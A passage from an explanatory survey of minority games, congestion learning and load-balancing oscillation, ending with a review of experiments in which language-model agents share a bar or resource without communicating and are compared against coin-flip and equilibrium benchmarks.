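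The cancellation at minimum volatility means that the agents' choices are slightly negatively correlated. With 101 agents, a volatility of 0.22 corresponds to an average pairwise correlation of about −0.008, and the lowest possible value is −0.01. The volatility of 4.2 at m = 3 corresponds to about +0.03.

### Unpredictable but still wasteful

The crowd-anticrowd sum gives the size of the swings but not their timing. Savit and colleagues found that in the crowded phase, large swings tend to come at even-numbered occurrences of a history. Suppose the history 010 comes up for the first time. The agents have no reason to prefer either side, so they split almost evenly, and side 1 happens to win. Every strategy that picks side 1 after 010 gains a point, so agents prefer those strategies the next time 010 comes up. If each agent's two strategies were otherwise tied, about 75% of agents would choose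 side 1, because that many hold at least one strategy that picks it. Side 0 then wins easily, the strategies that pick it catch up, and at the third occurrence the agents split almost evenly again. Points from other histories blur this pattern, so most of the swings are smaller than in this example.

Giving each agent more strategies makes crowding worse. If every agent held all possible strategies, they would all favour the same one the second time a given history of outcomes occurred, and the whole population would move to one side.

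This rhythm keeps the agents from predicting the winning side. The two sides take turns winning after any given history, so each wins half the time. In a game with m = 4 and 101 agents, Savit and colleagues found that side 1 won almost exactly half the time after each of the 16 histories, and that no agent won significantly more than half its rounds. An observer who looked at the last five winners instead of four would have found patterns, because the agents had removed only those visible in the last four.

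If the two sides of the game stand for buying and selling, economists would call such a system efficient, because nobody in it can profit from the available information. But its agents would share a resource better by tossing coins. The operator of a service therefore can't conclude that its users are spreading out well just because past overloads show no pattern. Above the transition, some patterns remain, some agents win more than half the time, and the group as a whole does better than chance.

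In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina explain why the two go together. They exactly solved a simplified version of the game for very large populations, in which each round's history is drawn at random and an agent's gain or loss is proportional to the gap between the two sides. They measured how predictable the game is with a quantity H, which is calculated by averaging the gap over all the rounds with the same history, then taking the mean of the squares of these averages. For example, if side 0 is usually larger after the history 010, a newcomer could profit by choosing side 1 whenever 010 came up. They proved that the agents' learning always lowers H until it reaches its minimum. Although each agent is only trying to win, together they minimize predictability, and nothing in the process directly reduces the total waste.

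Their formula for the volatility has two parts:

volatility = H/N + (1 − Q)/2.

The first part is the predictable imbalance that the agents haven't removed. The second comes from agents that still switch between their two strategies. Q is 1 if every agent always uses just one of its strategies and 0 if every agent uses both equally often. At α = 2.5, the two parts are 0.32 and 0.30. At the transition, H reaches zero and only the second part remains, at 0.11.

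The transition happens when the number of agents that can still adjust equals the number of average gaps to close. There are 2ᵐ of these gaps, one per history, and each agent can adjust only how often it uses each strategy. Many agents can't help close the gaps because one of their strategies is so much better than the other that they always use it. When α falls to 0.3374, about two thirds of the agents are stuck this way, and the number remaining exactly equals the number of histories. With any more agents, there are many ways to make every average gap zero. No pattern is left to hold the agents to one of them, so their scores can swing back and forth together, and the gaps in individual rounds are large even though they average zero.

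### Does the record have to be true?

A longer memory helped agents in the minority game only because it gave them a larger set of possible strategies, not because they understood the past better. Cavagna tested this in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* by replacing the true history in each round with a random string of zeros and ones that all the agents saw. With up to 101 agents, the random histories gave the same volatility as the true ones at every memory length, including the same minimum.

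Cavagna then gave each agent a different invented history, and the agents did exactly as well as coin flips, whatever the values of m and S. To coordinate, the agents need information that they all share, but in this game it need not be true. The shared clock in Cigler and Faltings's channel game works for the same reason. The shared history in the minority game also causes the stampedes in the crowded phase, so removing it would improve results there but worsen them near the minimum.

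Challet and Marsili replied in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* that the two versions agree only in the crowded phase. Above the transition, one side wins more often after some histories, so some histories occur more often than others in the true record. This has the same effect as having fewer histories, which lowers the effective α. Volatility and predictability are therefore lower with real histories than with uniformly random ones. *Influence of external information in the minority game* also reports a difference only outside the crowded phase.

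Later simulations found differences between the original game and the version with random histories in the crowded phase too. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* reports them at α below about 0.2, and Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, also report a substantial gap there. Cavagna's claim that memory is completely irrelevant is therefore wrong. Challet and Marsili still consider the two versions qualitatively similar, and the dispute is about how large the swings are, not about whether a crowded phase exists.

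### Small changes in how agents learn

In the original game, a lead of one point is enough to make an agent switch strategies. Cavagna, Garrahan, Giardina and Sherrington (1999) studied the thermal minority game, in which a better score only makes an agent more likely to use a strategy. It is called thermal because the amount of randomness plays a role similar to temperature. Challet and colleagues report that volatility in the crowded phase drops suddenly once choices become random enough. They explain that stampedes depend on small leads that keep shifting between strategies, so agents stop switching all together if such a lead changes their probabilities only slightly. Without stampedes, the formula above limits volatility in the crowded phase to 0.5, because H is zero and Q can't be negative. For the population with m = 3, that would be at least a fourfold improvement. The added randomness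 also slows learning, because the same setting controls both.

A second change concerns the agent's own effect on the result. In the third round of the five-agent game, E had to flip a coin while the other four agents were split evenly. Suppose the coin sent E to side 1. Side 0 wins, so E gives a point to its other strategy, which would have picked side 0. But if E had followed that strategy, side 0 would have had three agents and lost. The mistaken point makes E more likely to switch to that strategy.

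Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, worked out what happens when agents correct for their own effect on the outcome. In their version, an agent's loss grows with the size of the majority, and the agent's own choice always adds one to the side it is on. This makes the strategy in use look slightly worse than the one not in use. With 101 agents choosing at random, the gap between the sides is typically about 10, much larger than this error of 1. But the error adds up because it always points the same way, while the gap keeps changing sign.

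Agents that fully correct for their own effect on the outcome reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent settles permanently on one strategy. Their learning then reduces volatility itself, not only predictability. With two strategies per agent, volatility is close to (1 − 1/√(πα))², which gives 0.42 at m = 8 and 0.08 at m = 6, compared with 0.62 and 0.22 without the correction. The crowded phase disappears, and volatility keeps falling as more agents join.

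Agents can make the correction without knowing what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Marsili and colleagues have each agent add a small bonus to the score of the strategy it is using. In a large, crowded population, even a tiny bonus reduces volatility substantially, because nothing else keeps the agents from switching strategies. The bonus works like the rule in musical chairs that an agent with a place should keep it, except that here the agent also stays a little longer after losing.

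Both changes come from theory about agents that all learn in the same way. They suggest that agents crowd less when they are slow to abandon a choice, and Challet and Zhang's simulations are consistent with this. With 1,001 agents and m = 5, average success fell as the number of strategies per agent rose from 2 to 9, because agents with more strategies kept switching to whichever had just done well. Agents that switched more often generally won less.

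Challet and Zhang also let the population evolve by periodically replacing the worst player with a copy of the best, which kept the same strategies but started with zero points. If copies sometimes received one new strategy, the swings shrank over time. If copying was perfect, the population eventually consisted entirely of copies of one player, and the swings became enormous. The copies could still make different choices because they had started at different times and had different scores, but these differences were far too small to spread them out.

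These simulations also show unfairness between agents, which volatility does not measure. With 1,001 agents, m = 10 and five strategies each, the best and worst players mostly stayed the best and worst, and the gap between them grew steadily. Yet every strategy scores about the same over a long game. The worst players did badly because they had drawn a bad combination of strategies and used them at the wrong times.

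### Other capacities and more resources

In the minority game, each side has room for half the population. Challet and Zhang mention that Arthur's 60% rule gave similar results, and Marsili and colleagues point out that Arthur's bar problem has the same structure, except that crowding starts at a different level of attendance.

However, the strategies have to suit the capacity. Suppose side 1 means going to the bar, and the agents fill in their tables with fair coin flips, as in the minority game. A typical table then sends its owner to the bar after half of the histories. With 60 places for 100 agents, tables with more visits than that do better, but long tables all come close to one half, so agents have little to choose from. With two strategies and m = 3, an agent that always uses the table with more visits goes about 60% of the time, just enough to fill the bar. With m = 6 it goes only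 53.5% of the time, so more than six places would be empty on an average night, however well the agents learned. The longer memory reduces the swings in attendance but keeps the average too low. Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2004) avoid this problem by giving their agents rules that suit the bar's capacity, and with one family of such rules they find that the bar behaves much like the minority game.

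Agents often have more than two places to choose from. In the parallel minority game there are D places, and each of the N agents can use only two of them, which it draws at random. An agent wants to be at the less crowded of its two, but other agents with different pairs also use both, so every move affects other games. Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated 101 places with an average of 21 to 151 agents each. These agents have no strategy tables. They see crowd sizes and move with a certain probability, and the three rules that the study compares differ only in what an agent knows:

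- The agent knows the average number of agents per place. It may leave if its own place has more than that.
- The agent knows how many agents are at its other place right now. It may leave if there are fewer there.
- The agent remembers how many agents were at its other place when it was last there. It may leave if there were fewer then than there are at its present place now.

The agents working from memory did best, at least in the more crowded populations. If agents chose at random, the variance in crowd sizes would grow in proportion to the average number of agents per place. With the memory rule, the variance fell slightly as that number grew. Vemula and Biswas attribute this to the age of the information. When all the agents see that a place is emptier, many move there at once. Agents that last visited at different times disagree about how crowded it is, so fewer move together.

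This seems to contradict Cavagna, whose agents gained nothing from having different information, but each of those agents saw a random string unrelated to the game. The agents in the parallel game have true information of different ages. They can still learn something about the crowds from it, and the differences in age keep them from acting together.

Relying on old information also has drawbacks. The memory rule takes longer to settle, and the settling time grows slightly faster than the number of agents per place. Eventually everyone stops moving, but the places are still not evenly filled. Some agents stay in the more crowded of their two places because they remember a crowd at the other and never go back to find that it left long ago.

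The number of agents per place also matters. *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game* (Tyagi, Biswas and Chakraborti, 2026) studies 500 places with about one agent each, and counts a place as overcrowded if it has more than one agent. With at most one agent per place on average, the population can reach a state in which nobody shares a place and nobody moves. Above that, some overcrowding is unavoidable, and agents keep switching. Just past this point, overcrowding grows almost in proportion to the excess of agents if agents compare their two places. If they react only when their own place is above average, it grows with roughly the 0.75th power of the excess, which is much steeper at first. An excess of 1% gives 0.01 under the first rule and 0.03 under the second, before multiplying by a constant that may differ between the rules. Agents that compare their options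 therefore cope better with a slight shortage of places, though both rules leave some agents crowded together while other places have room.

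## When does adapting to feedback cause oscillation?

Adapting to feedback causes oscillation when a population overcorrects an imbalance or keeps correcting it after it is gone. The 18 drivers who all left the main road at once overcorrected, since only 6 of them needed to move.

### Over-correction between two servers

Suppose 1,000 agents use two identical servers and 600 of them are on server A. Let d be the excess share on A, which is 10 percentage points here because an even split is 50%. After each round the agents learn d, and a share kd of the population changes servers. The excess in the next round is

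d − kd = (1 − k)d.

If k = 1, exactly 100 agents move and the servers balance at once. If k is below 1, too few move and the excess shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, too many move, so the excess switches servers every round but still shrinks. Above 2, the excess switches servers and grows, until most agents crowd onto one server and then onto the other.

k can reach 2 even when most agents stay where they are. With 600 agents on A, k = 2 means that 200 of them move, so each stays with probability 2/3. For the population to settle, the probability of moving must also fall as the excess falls. If each agent on the fuller server moves with probability 1/6 however small the excess is, the share of agents on A ends up alternating between 54.5% and 45.5%.

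Old information lowers the limit on k, because agents keep responding to an excess they have already removed. If their information is one round older, the excess in round t + 1 is dₜ − kdₜ₋₁, and k must stay below 1. If it is two rounds older, k must stay below about 0.62. The runs in the table start after the excess has been 10 points for several rounds.

| Information | k | Excess on A in rounds 0 to 8 | Result |
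|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Settles smoothly |
| Latest round | 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0 | Rings, then settles |
| Latest round | 2.2 | 10, −12, 14, −17, 21, −25, 30, −36, 43 | Grows |
| One round older | 0.5 | 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.3, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | Rings, then settles |
| One round older | 1.2 | 10, −2, −14, −12, 5, 19, 13, −10, −26 | Grows |
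| Two rounds older | 0.5 | 10, 5, 0, −5, −7.5, −7.5, −5, −1.3, 2.5 | Rings, settles slowly |
| Two rounds older | 0.8 | 10, 2, −6, −14, −16, −11, 0, 13, 22 | Grows |

If the information is m rounds older, the limit on k is 2 sin(π/(4m + 2)), which is about 0.15 when m = 10. At the limit, the swings repeat every 4m + 2 rounds, so when the information is old, a full swing takes roughly four times as long as the delay. An operator who sees demand swing at about that pace has reason to suspect over-correction.

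More frequent polling can make a stable population oscillate. Suppose the agents' load figures are always a minute old, and the agents start to poll twice as often. They then make twice as many corrections before the first one shows up in the figures, so each correction has to be about half as large to keep the population stable. If they keep the same rule, they will overshoot.

### Learning on two roads

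The same arithmetic applies to multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. Each agent keeps a probability for every option. After each round, it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that option's cost, where ε is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Options with higher costs lose probability, and they lose it faster when ε is larger.

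Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, let a large population of N drivers learn this way on two roads. The cost of a road is the number of drivers on it times a slope, u for the first road and v for the second. If a share x of the drivers takes the first road today, the share tomorrow is

x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))),

where a = (u + v) N ln(1/(1 − ε)) and b = v/(u + v).

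Here b is the balanced split, at which both roads have the same travel time. The parameter a combines the number of drivers, the learning rate and how steeply travel time rises with each extra driver, and a larger a makes the population react more strongly. Close to the balanced split, this map behaves like the server example with k = ab(1 − b), so the population settles at b as long as a is no greater than 2/(b(1 − b)). That limit is 8 if b is 0.5 and about 9.5 if b is 0.7.

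The table shows what happens past the limit for two identical roads and a learning rate of 1%, where each driver adds one unit to the cost of the road they use.

| Drivers (approx.) | a | Share on the first road | Pairwise correlation | Average cost (optimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 400 | up to 8 | settles at 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 440 | 8.8 | 25%, 75%, 25%, … | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 10 | 14%, 86%, 14%, … | 0.50 | 1.50 |
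| 800 | 16 | 2%, 98%, 2%, … | 0.92 | 1.92 |

When the population grows by only 10%, it goes from perfect balance to swings of 25 points either way. At twice the limit, it comes close to full herding. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average cost is 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)) times the optimum, which links the last two columns. If the drivers flip their own coins each day, their choices are correlated only because their probabilities move together, and the second term equals that correlation.

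With two different roads, the swings are less regular. In Chotibut and colleagues' example, where the balanced split is 0.7, the population first alternates between two splits as a rises, then repeats a cycle of four, and then becomes chaotic. They proved that every uneven balanced split leads to chaos once a is large enough. Cycles of every length then exist, and some populations' splits repeatedly come very close together and then separate again.

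The average share on each road still converges to b, even in chaos. In each round, the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) changes by −a(x − b). If x averaged more than b, these changes would add up and push the odds down without end, but the odds stay within fixed bounds. A transport planner who looked only at monthly averages would therefore see two balanced roads and miss the swings from round to round.

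The swings raise the drivers' average cost because drivers tend to be on a road when it is crowded. With 800 drivers, following the algorithm costs an average of about 760 per trip, while a single driver who took the same road every day would average about 400.

### Learning slowly enough

Game theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between its average cost and that of the best single option in hindsight. Multiplicative weights has no regret in the long run if its learning rate ε shrinks, for example as 1/√t in round t. With 10,000 drivers on the two identical roads, however, ε must fall to 0.0004 before a drops below 8, which takes 6.25 million rounds. Chotibut and colleagues add that a can stay above 8 forever if the population also grows.

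Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, proved that in almost all congestion games with individual agents, multiplicative-weights learning with small steps converges to an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Whitehead found the same kind of sorting among bar guests who learn by reinforcement.

A small change in the formula can determine whether learning converges. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) compares two versions of the algorithm with fixed learning rates. One multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost and always converges to an equilibrium. The other, which the drivers use, multiplies it by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost and can cycle or become chaotic. The two factors are almost equal when ε × cost is small. But the first must stay positive,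 so its learning rate must be below one divided by the highest possible cost. On two identical roads, this keeps k at 1 or below. The second is positive for any ε below 1, so its response to high costs has no such limit.

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study roads where travel time rises as the pth power of traffic. They proved that two other standard algorithms can also become chaotic on these roads, or settle into swings whose average travel time is 2ᵖ times the optimum. This happens when all drivers are on the same one of two identical roads, because doubling the ideal traffic multiplies travel time by 2ᵖ, or by 16 when p = 4. At equilibrium, the worst possible ratio to the optimum grows more slowly than p.

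Piliouras and colleagues point out that the usual proofs of convergence divide the learning rate by the greatest possible congestion, which is on the order of Nᵖ. For 1,000 agents and p = 1, that is a thousandfold reduction. Agents learning that slowly would keep the roads balanced on an ordinary day, but they would barely respond if one road closed.

The limit still applies when fast and slow learners are mixed. In the server example, the total excess depends on the average of the agents' values of k. If 80% of agents have k = 0.5 and 20% have k = 10, the average is 2.4 and the swings grow, so a minority of very reactive agents can destabilize the system. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) cites earlier findings that chaos persists when learning rates differ between agents or adapt over time, but that gradually forgetting old costs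 can prevent it under some conditions.

Metaxas and Sapsis then add a belief, shared by all agents, about the risk of a rare disaster on one road. In some cases the balanced split stays stable, but equally persistent cycles or chaos also become possible, and the population's starting point determines which outcome it reaches. One large shock could therefore make a population that has been steady for months start oscillating and not settle again on its own.

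### Programs that compete for processors

Computer scientists found these swings in the late 1980s, when they studied networks of programs that choose their own processors. Huberman and Hogg described such "computational ecologies" in 1988. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) reports that their agents chose resources using old information about other agents' preferences, and that the population could be stable, oscillating or chaotic. In 1989, simulations by Kephart, Hogg and Huberman matched the equation.

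Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out this model for two resources. Agents reconsider at random moments, at an average rate r. An agent that reconsiders compares the payoffs of both resources, with some random error, and picks the one that looks better. If f is the share on the first resource, then

df/dt = −r (f − P),

where P is the probability of preferring the first resource, given how many agents were using it a time τ ago. With τ = 0, this population cannot oscillate. Agents that reconsider at different moments with fresh information move steadily towards the balance point. The drivers on the two roads overshoot because they all update at once, and agents that reconsider at different moments overshoot only if their information is old.

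In Youssefmir and Huberman's example, the two resources give the same payoff when 75% of agents use the first. With the example's level of error in agents' judgments, the equilibrium is at 70%, and it is stable only if the information is younger than about 0.6 of the average time between an agent's decisions. Agents that decide twice as often therefore need information half as old. Making the errors four times as large prevents oscillation however old the information is, but the population then settles at 62%, a worse split because it is further from 75%.

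Hogg and Huberman proposed a different remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Agents switch to strategies that perform better, which turns an almost uniform population into a varied one and stops the oscillations. In the version that Youssefmir and Huberman describe, 100 strategies differ only in how old their information is, with delays from 5 to 45 time units. At first 99% of the agents use the shortest delay and the population swings wildly. The swings die out as agents switch strategies.

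In the server example, the population can benefit when some agents have older information than others. If everyone's information is one round older than the latest, k must stay below 1. If a third of the agents have the latest figures, a third have figures one round older and a third have figures two rounds older, the average age is the same but the limit rises to 1.5, because the agents no longer all respond to the same past excess at the same time.

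The swings can return after the population settles. Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents and found long calm periods interrupted by sudden bursts of swings. Many mixes of strategies keep the population stable, and nothing holds it to any one of them, so the mix drifts at random as agents switch and sometimes becomes unstable. The swings then make some strategies perform better than others again, and the population returns to a stable mix. When agents switched strategies more often, the bursts were shorter but more frequent.

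Other kinds of variety have different side effects. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, gave agents either different preferences between the resources or different costs of switching. They proved that in very large populations, the different preferences make agents settle on a worse split, while the different switching costs don't change where they settle. In their experiments, switching costs also produced stable populations with nearly optimal payoffs under some conditions. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, suggested that operators could damp oscillations by giving agents selectively false information.

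### Joining the shortest queue

Joining the shortest queue is often the best thing a job can do if load figures are current. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher studied what happens when they are out of date. In his main simulations, jobs arrive at 100 servers that are busy 90% of the time. The jobs can't communicate, and they choose a server using a bulletin board that shows old queue lengths. A job that picks a server at random spends, on average, 10 times the average job length in the system.

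Jobs that joined the shortest posted queue did worse than jobs that chose at random, even when the posted queue lengths were only slightly out of date. If the queue lengths are 5 time units old, about 450 jobs arrive before the first of them is counted. If ten servers look empty, all 450 jobs go to those ten, which can finish only about 50 in that time. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behavior and compares it to shoppers who hear that a new checkout has opened.

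A small amount of randomness prevents most of the damage. If each job looks at two randomly chosen servers and joins the shorter queue, only 2% of jobs look at any given server, so it can attract at most about 9 of the 450. Jobs using this rule spent an average of 3.2 units in the system when the figures were 1 unit old, 4.9 when they were 5 units old and 6.7 when they were 10 units old. Looking at three servers was worse than looking at two over a wide range of delays. In *Balanced allocation*, Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) found a similar reversal with 1,000 servers. Checking four queues worked better than checking two when the data were fresh, but worse when they were very stale.

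Varying the age of the information also worked. When Mitzenmacher gave each job information of a random age instead of a fixed age, keeping the average the same, all the rules did much better, including joining the shortest queue. The benefit grew as the ages varied more. As in the parallel minority game, the differences in age kept the jobs from all moving together. Mitzenmacher adds that some jobs also had almost current information.

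Self-interest only partly limits the herding. Mitzenmacher let some jobs ignore the two-server rule and go to the shortest posted queue. When the posted queue lengths were 1 unit old and 1% of jobs did this, those jobs spent 2.2 units in the system and the others spent 3.2. When the lengths were 5 units old, the rule-breakers still gained if they were 1% of all jobs, broke even at 5%, and did much worse than the others at 25% (7.2 against 5.7). At 25%, the average for all jobs was 6.1, up from 4.9. When the lengths were 10 units old, the rule-breakers didn't gain even at 1%.

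Jobs can also correct the board themselves. If each arriving job adds itself to the posted length of the queue it joins, later jobs see the change immediately. This method did better than the two-server rule when the board was otherwise rarely updated. The TranSend system, an early web service whose queues had oscillated rapidly, used essentially the same fix. However, it requires a shared record that every job can write to, which is in effect a way of sending messages.

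### Larger populations and faster polling

Adding agents to a service of fixed size raises a in proportion, so a population can share well for a long time and then begin to oscillate after modest growth. If the operator adds capacity at the same rate, each agent contributes less to the load and a stays the same. The risk of oscillation therefore rises when the population grows faster than capacity, or when agents react more strongly or poll more often without getting fresher information. Private randomness does not remove this risk if all the agents adjust their probabilities together.

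These thresholds are unlikely to carry over exactly to real services. In the two-road game, the cost of a road rises steadily with each driver, but many services respond at almost the same speed until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply. Since a depends on how steeply costs rise, the same agents might share a quiet service without oscillating and start to oscillate only when it gets busy.

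Drivers who use multiplicative weights also learn the travel time on both roads, whereas an agent that calls a service usually learns only about the one it used. Some agents' information would then be older than others', which could reduce the swings. The evidence from people doesn't support this, since the groups in Selten and colleagues' experiment swung slightly more when they saw the travel time on only one road.

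Another simplification is that the agents never notice the pattern they create. In the example with 800 drivers, anyone who took yesterday's crowded road would find it almost empty today. Multiplicative weights cannot exploit this, because it adds up past costs without regard to their order. Some people in the two-road experiment did switch roads after a good trip. A few such agents would dampen the swings, but if every agent spotted the same pattern, they would all move together again, one step out of phase.

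## Do language-model agents do better than coin flips?

In most tests so far, groups of language-model agents that share a resource without communicating have matched independent coin flips or done worse. Stronger models have not reliably done better. How poor these results look depends on the payoffs and on the odds of the coin used for comparison.

Each language-model agent reads a prompt that describes the game and some past rounds, then writes its choice. Unlike the bar guests and drivers, it has no fixed learning rule. The agents run separately, so none sees what the others write.

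### Four agents and two places

Mori and Johnson ran the most direct test, a set of 43 bar games that each lasted 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and room at the bar for one or two. The smaller models were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

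An agent scored +1 if it requested the resource and there was room, or if it held back in a round when the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it scored −1. The prompt asked each agent to maximize its total score. Most prompts also gave the agent a personality in a sentence or two. To add randomness, some games reversed the agent's final choice 15% of the time, and others relied on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how variable its output is.

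With four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by an independent coin flip with p = C/N = 0.5, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents did worse than coin flips and that more capable models made overload worse.

The personality prompts made an even bigger difference. With three agents and one place, Mori and Johnson gave all three agents the same personality, using only the larger models:

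| Personality of all three agents | Rounds in overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse (prefers to avoid crowds) | 25% |
| Contrarian (does the opposite of what most people will do) | 70% |
| Trend-follower (expects recent attendance to continue) | 81% |
| Optimist (expects the bar not to be too crowded) | 89% |
| *Coins with p = 1/3* | *25.9%* |
| *Coins with p = 1/2* | *50%* |

Three contrarians can do badly in this game because they read the same history, expect the same majority and all oppose it. Mori and Johnson suggest that after several crowded rounds, the contrarians expected low attendance and so made requests.

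Mori and Johnson also sorted all 154 agents by behavior, using a clustering algorithm that they set to find three groups:

| Group | Agents | Rounds in which the agent made a request | Rounds in which it requested during an overload | Longest wait for a place (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 74 | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 42 | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 38 | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |

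The opportunistic agents made the most requests. Three of them requested in every round and never got a place. Three conservative agents also got no place in 100 rounds, because they rarely requested one. No group behaved like a coin flip with a steady request probability near C/N. The groups partly reflect the prompts, since 58% of the risk-averse agents were conservative and about three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic.

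### What would self-interested agents do?

The 31.25% benchmark describes agents that try to match demand to capacity. The language-model agents were instead prompted to get a high score, so a second benchmark is the symmetric equilibrium of the game they were playing.

Suppose there are four agents and two places, and each of the other three agents requests with probability p. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the others does, which has probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)². An agent that holds back wins only if all three others request, which has probability p³. If exactly two others request, it loses either way. In equilibrium, requesting and holding back must be equally good:

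(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³, which simplifies to 1 − 3p² + p³ = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.653. The resource overloads when three or four agents request it, which happens with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57%.

The table compares this with other ways of playing. Its third column gives the request probability that would produce each overload rate if the agents acted independently.

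| Four agents, two places | Rounds in overload | Equivalent p | Average score per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents always request, two never do | 0% | – | 0 |
| Independent coins, p = C/N | 31.25% | 0.50 | −0.375 |
| Smaller models | 53.8% | 0.64 | – |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 57% | 0.65 | −0.44 |
| Larger models | 72.5% | 0.74 | – |
| Three agents always request, one never does | 100% | – | −0.5 |

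Both the smaller and the larger models overloaded the resource more often than agents flipping fair coins would. Compared with agents that play the equilibrium perfectly, the larger models overloaded it more often and the smaller models slightly less often. The smaller models' overloads are therefore not a sign of poor reasoning, because the scoring rewards requests. If the other three agents flip fair coins, an agent that always requests wins half its rounds, while one that always holds back wins one in eight. So although the group does better when everyone flips fair coins, each agent gains by requesting more often.

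This pressure to request comes from the penalty for holding back when there was room. If holding back always scored 0, as in Farago and colleagues' version of the bar, the equilibrium for four agents and two places would be p = 0.5, and 31.25% of rounds would be overloaded. With the penalty, even permanent overload can be an equilibrium. If three agents always request, none of them gains by stopping, because requests would fall to two and the agent that stopped would lose a point for holding back.

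In the personality games, with three agents and one place, the same calculation gives an equilibrium of p = 0.5, at which the resource is overloaded in 50% of rounds. The contrarians, trend-followers and optimists all overloaded it more often than that, so they did badly by either benchmark.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to correlation, since agents that reason alike act alike. But four independent agents that each request 74% of the time would also overload the resource in 72.5% of rounds. In the personality games, a diversity measure based on pairwise correlations was between 2.88 and 2.98 out of a possible 3, so the agents' choices were barely correlated. Mori and Johnson warn that this measure can be high even when all the agents request nearly all the time. In that case, the overloads would come from agents requesting too often on average, and herding would not be needed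 to explain them.

### Two figures that don't fit together

The result for the larger models also conflicts with Mori and Johnson's report that 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent experiments with larger models were in the aggressive group, whose members made requests during an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average.

With two places, every overloaded round has at least three requests. If 72.5% of rounds overloaded, the four agents' rates must therefore average at least 54% (3 × 72.5% ÷ 4). The 19 agents can't be far enough above their group's average to reach that, because the rates of all 42 members add up to about 8.7 and these 19 would need at least 9.9. Conversely, four agents with rates of 20.6% could overload the resource in at most 27.5% of rounds, which is less often than coin flips would.

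The two figures conflict, so either the 72.5% comes from different games or one of the figures is wrong. If the group averages are right, the larger models did better than coin flips.

Mori and Johnson caution that the number of agents, the capacity, the model, the personality and the source of randomness all varied between the 43 games, so differences in prompts could explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models. They also report no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. The claim that larger models do worse is therefore the weakest part of their study, but the effect of the personality prompts is large enough to be credible despite these problems.

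### When staying at home is safe

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, found that larger models failed in the opposite way. Ten copies of one model played Arthur's bar for 20 rounds. Each agent earned 10 for going to an uncrowded bar, 0 for going to a crowded one and 5 for staying at home. With 10 agents and 6 places, each agent goes with probability of about 0.61 in the symmetric equilibrium, close to the C/N benchmark of 0.6.

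The score ran from 0 to 100 and measured how close attendance stayed to 60%. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 scored 76, the middle one 60 and the largest 21. GPT-4 Turbo scored 23, while three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 64 and 75. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores of GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama to excessive caution, because these agents mostly stayed home.

The smaller models' scores were partly luck. GPT-3.5 went to the bar about half the time regardless of the bar's capacity, which helped its score because the capacity was 60%. It would have done badly with a capacity of 20% or 90%. GPT-4o scored 70, but its results varied so much between runs that the average is not very informative.

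The larger models left places empty in Huang and colleagues' game but overfilled them in Mori and Johnson's. The payoffs are a likely reason, since staying at home guaranteed a middling payoff in the first game and risked a penalty in the second. An operator therefore can't tell from one such test whether the same model will crowd a service or leave it idle.

### Seven very small models

Johnson, who co-authored the bar experiments, also tested much simpler agents in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). The seven agents ran on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a phone or a medical device. The experiment covered capacities from 1 to 6.

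The models only forecast demand, and a program outside them made the decisions. Each model received a string of digits showing the number of requests in each recent round, and gave a probability for each possible next digit. The program added up the probabilities of all digits up to the capacity, C, to get the forecast chance of finding room. It then combined this chance with a number called the agent's disposition, which ran from 1 (follow the forecast) to 0 (do the opposite), and flipped a coin with the resulting probability to make the agent's decision. The models never received the capacity or the number of agents.

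Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Every agent flips a coin with p = C/N.
2. All agents use the same model, and their dispositions change with their scores.
3. The agents use different models and always follow their forecasts.
4. The agents use different models, and their dispositions change with their scores.
5. The agents also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes.

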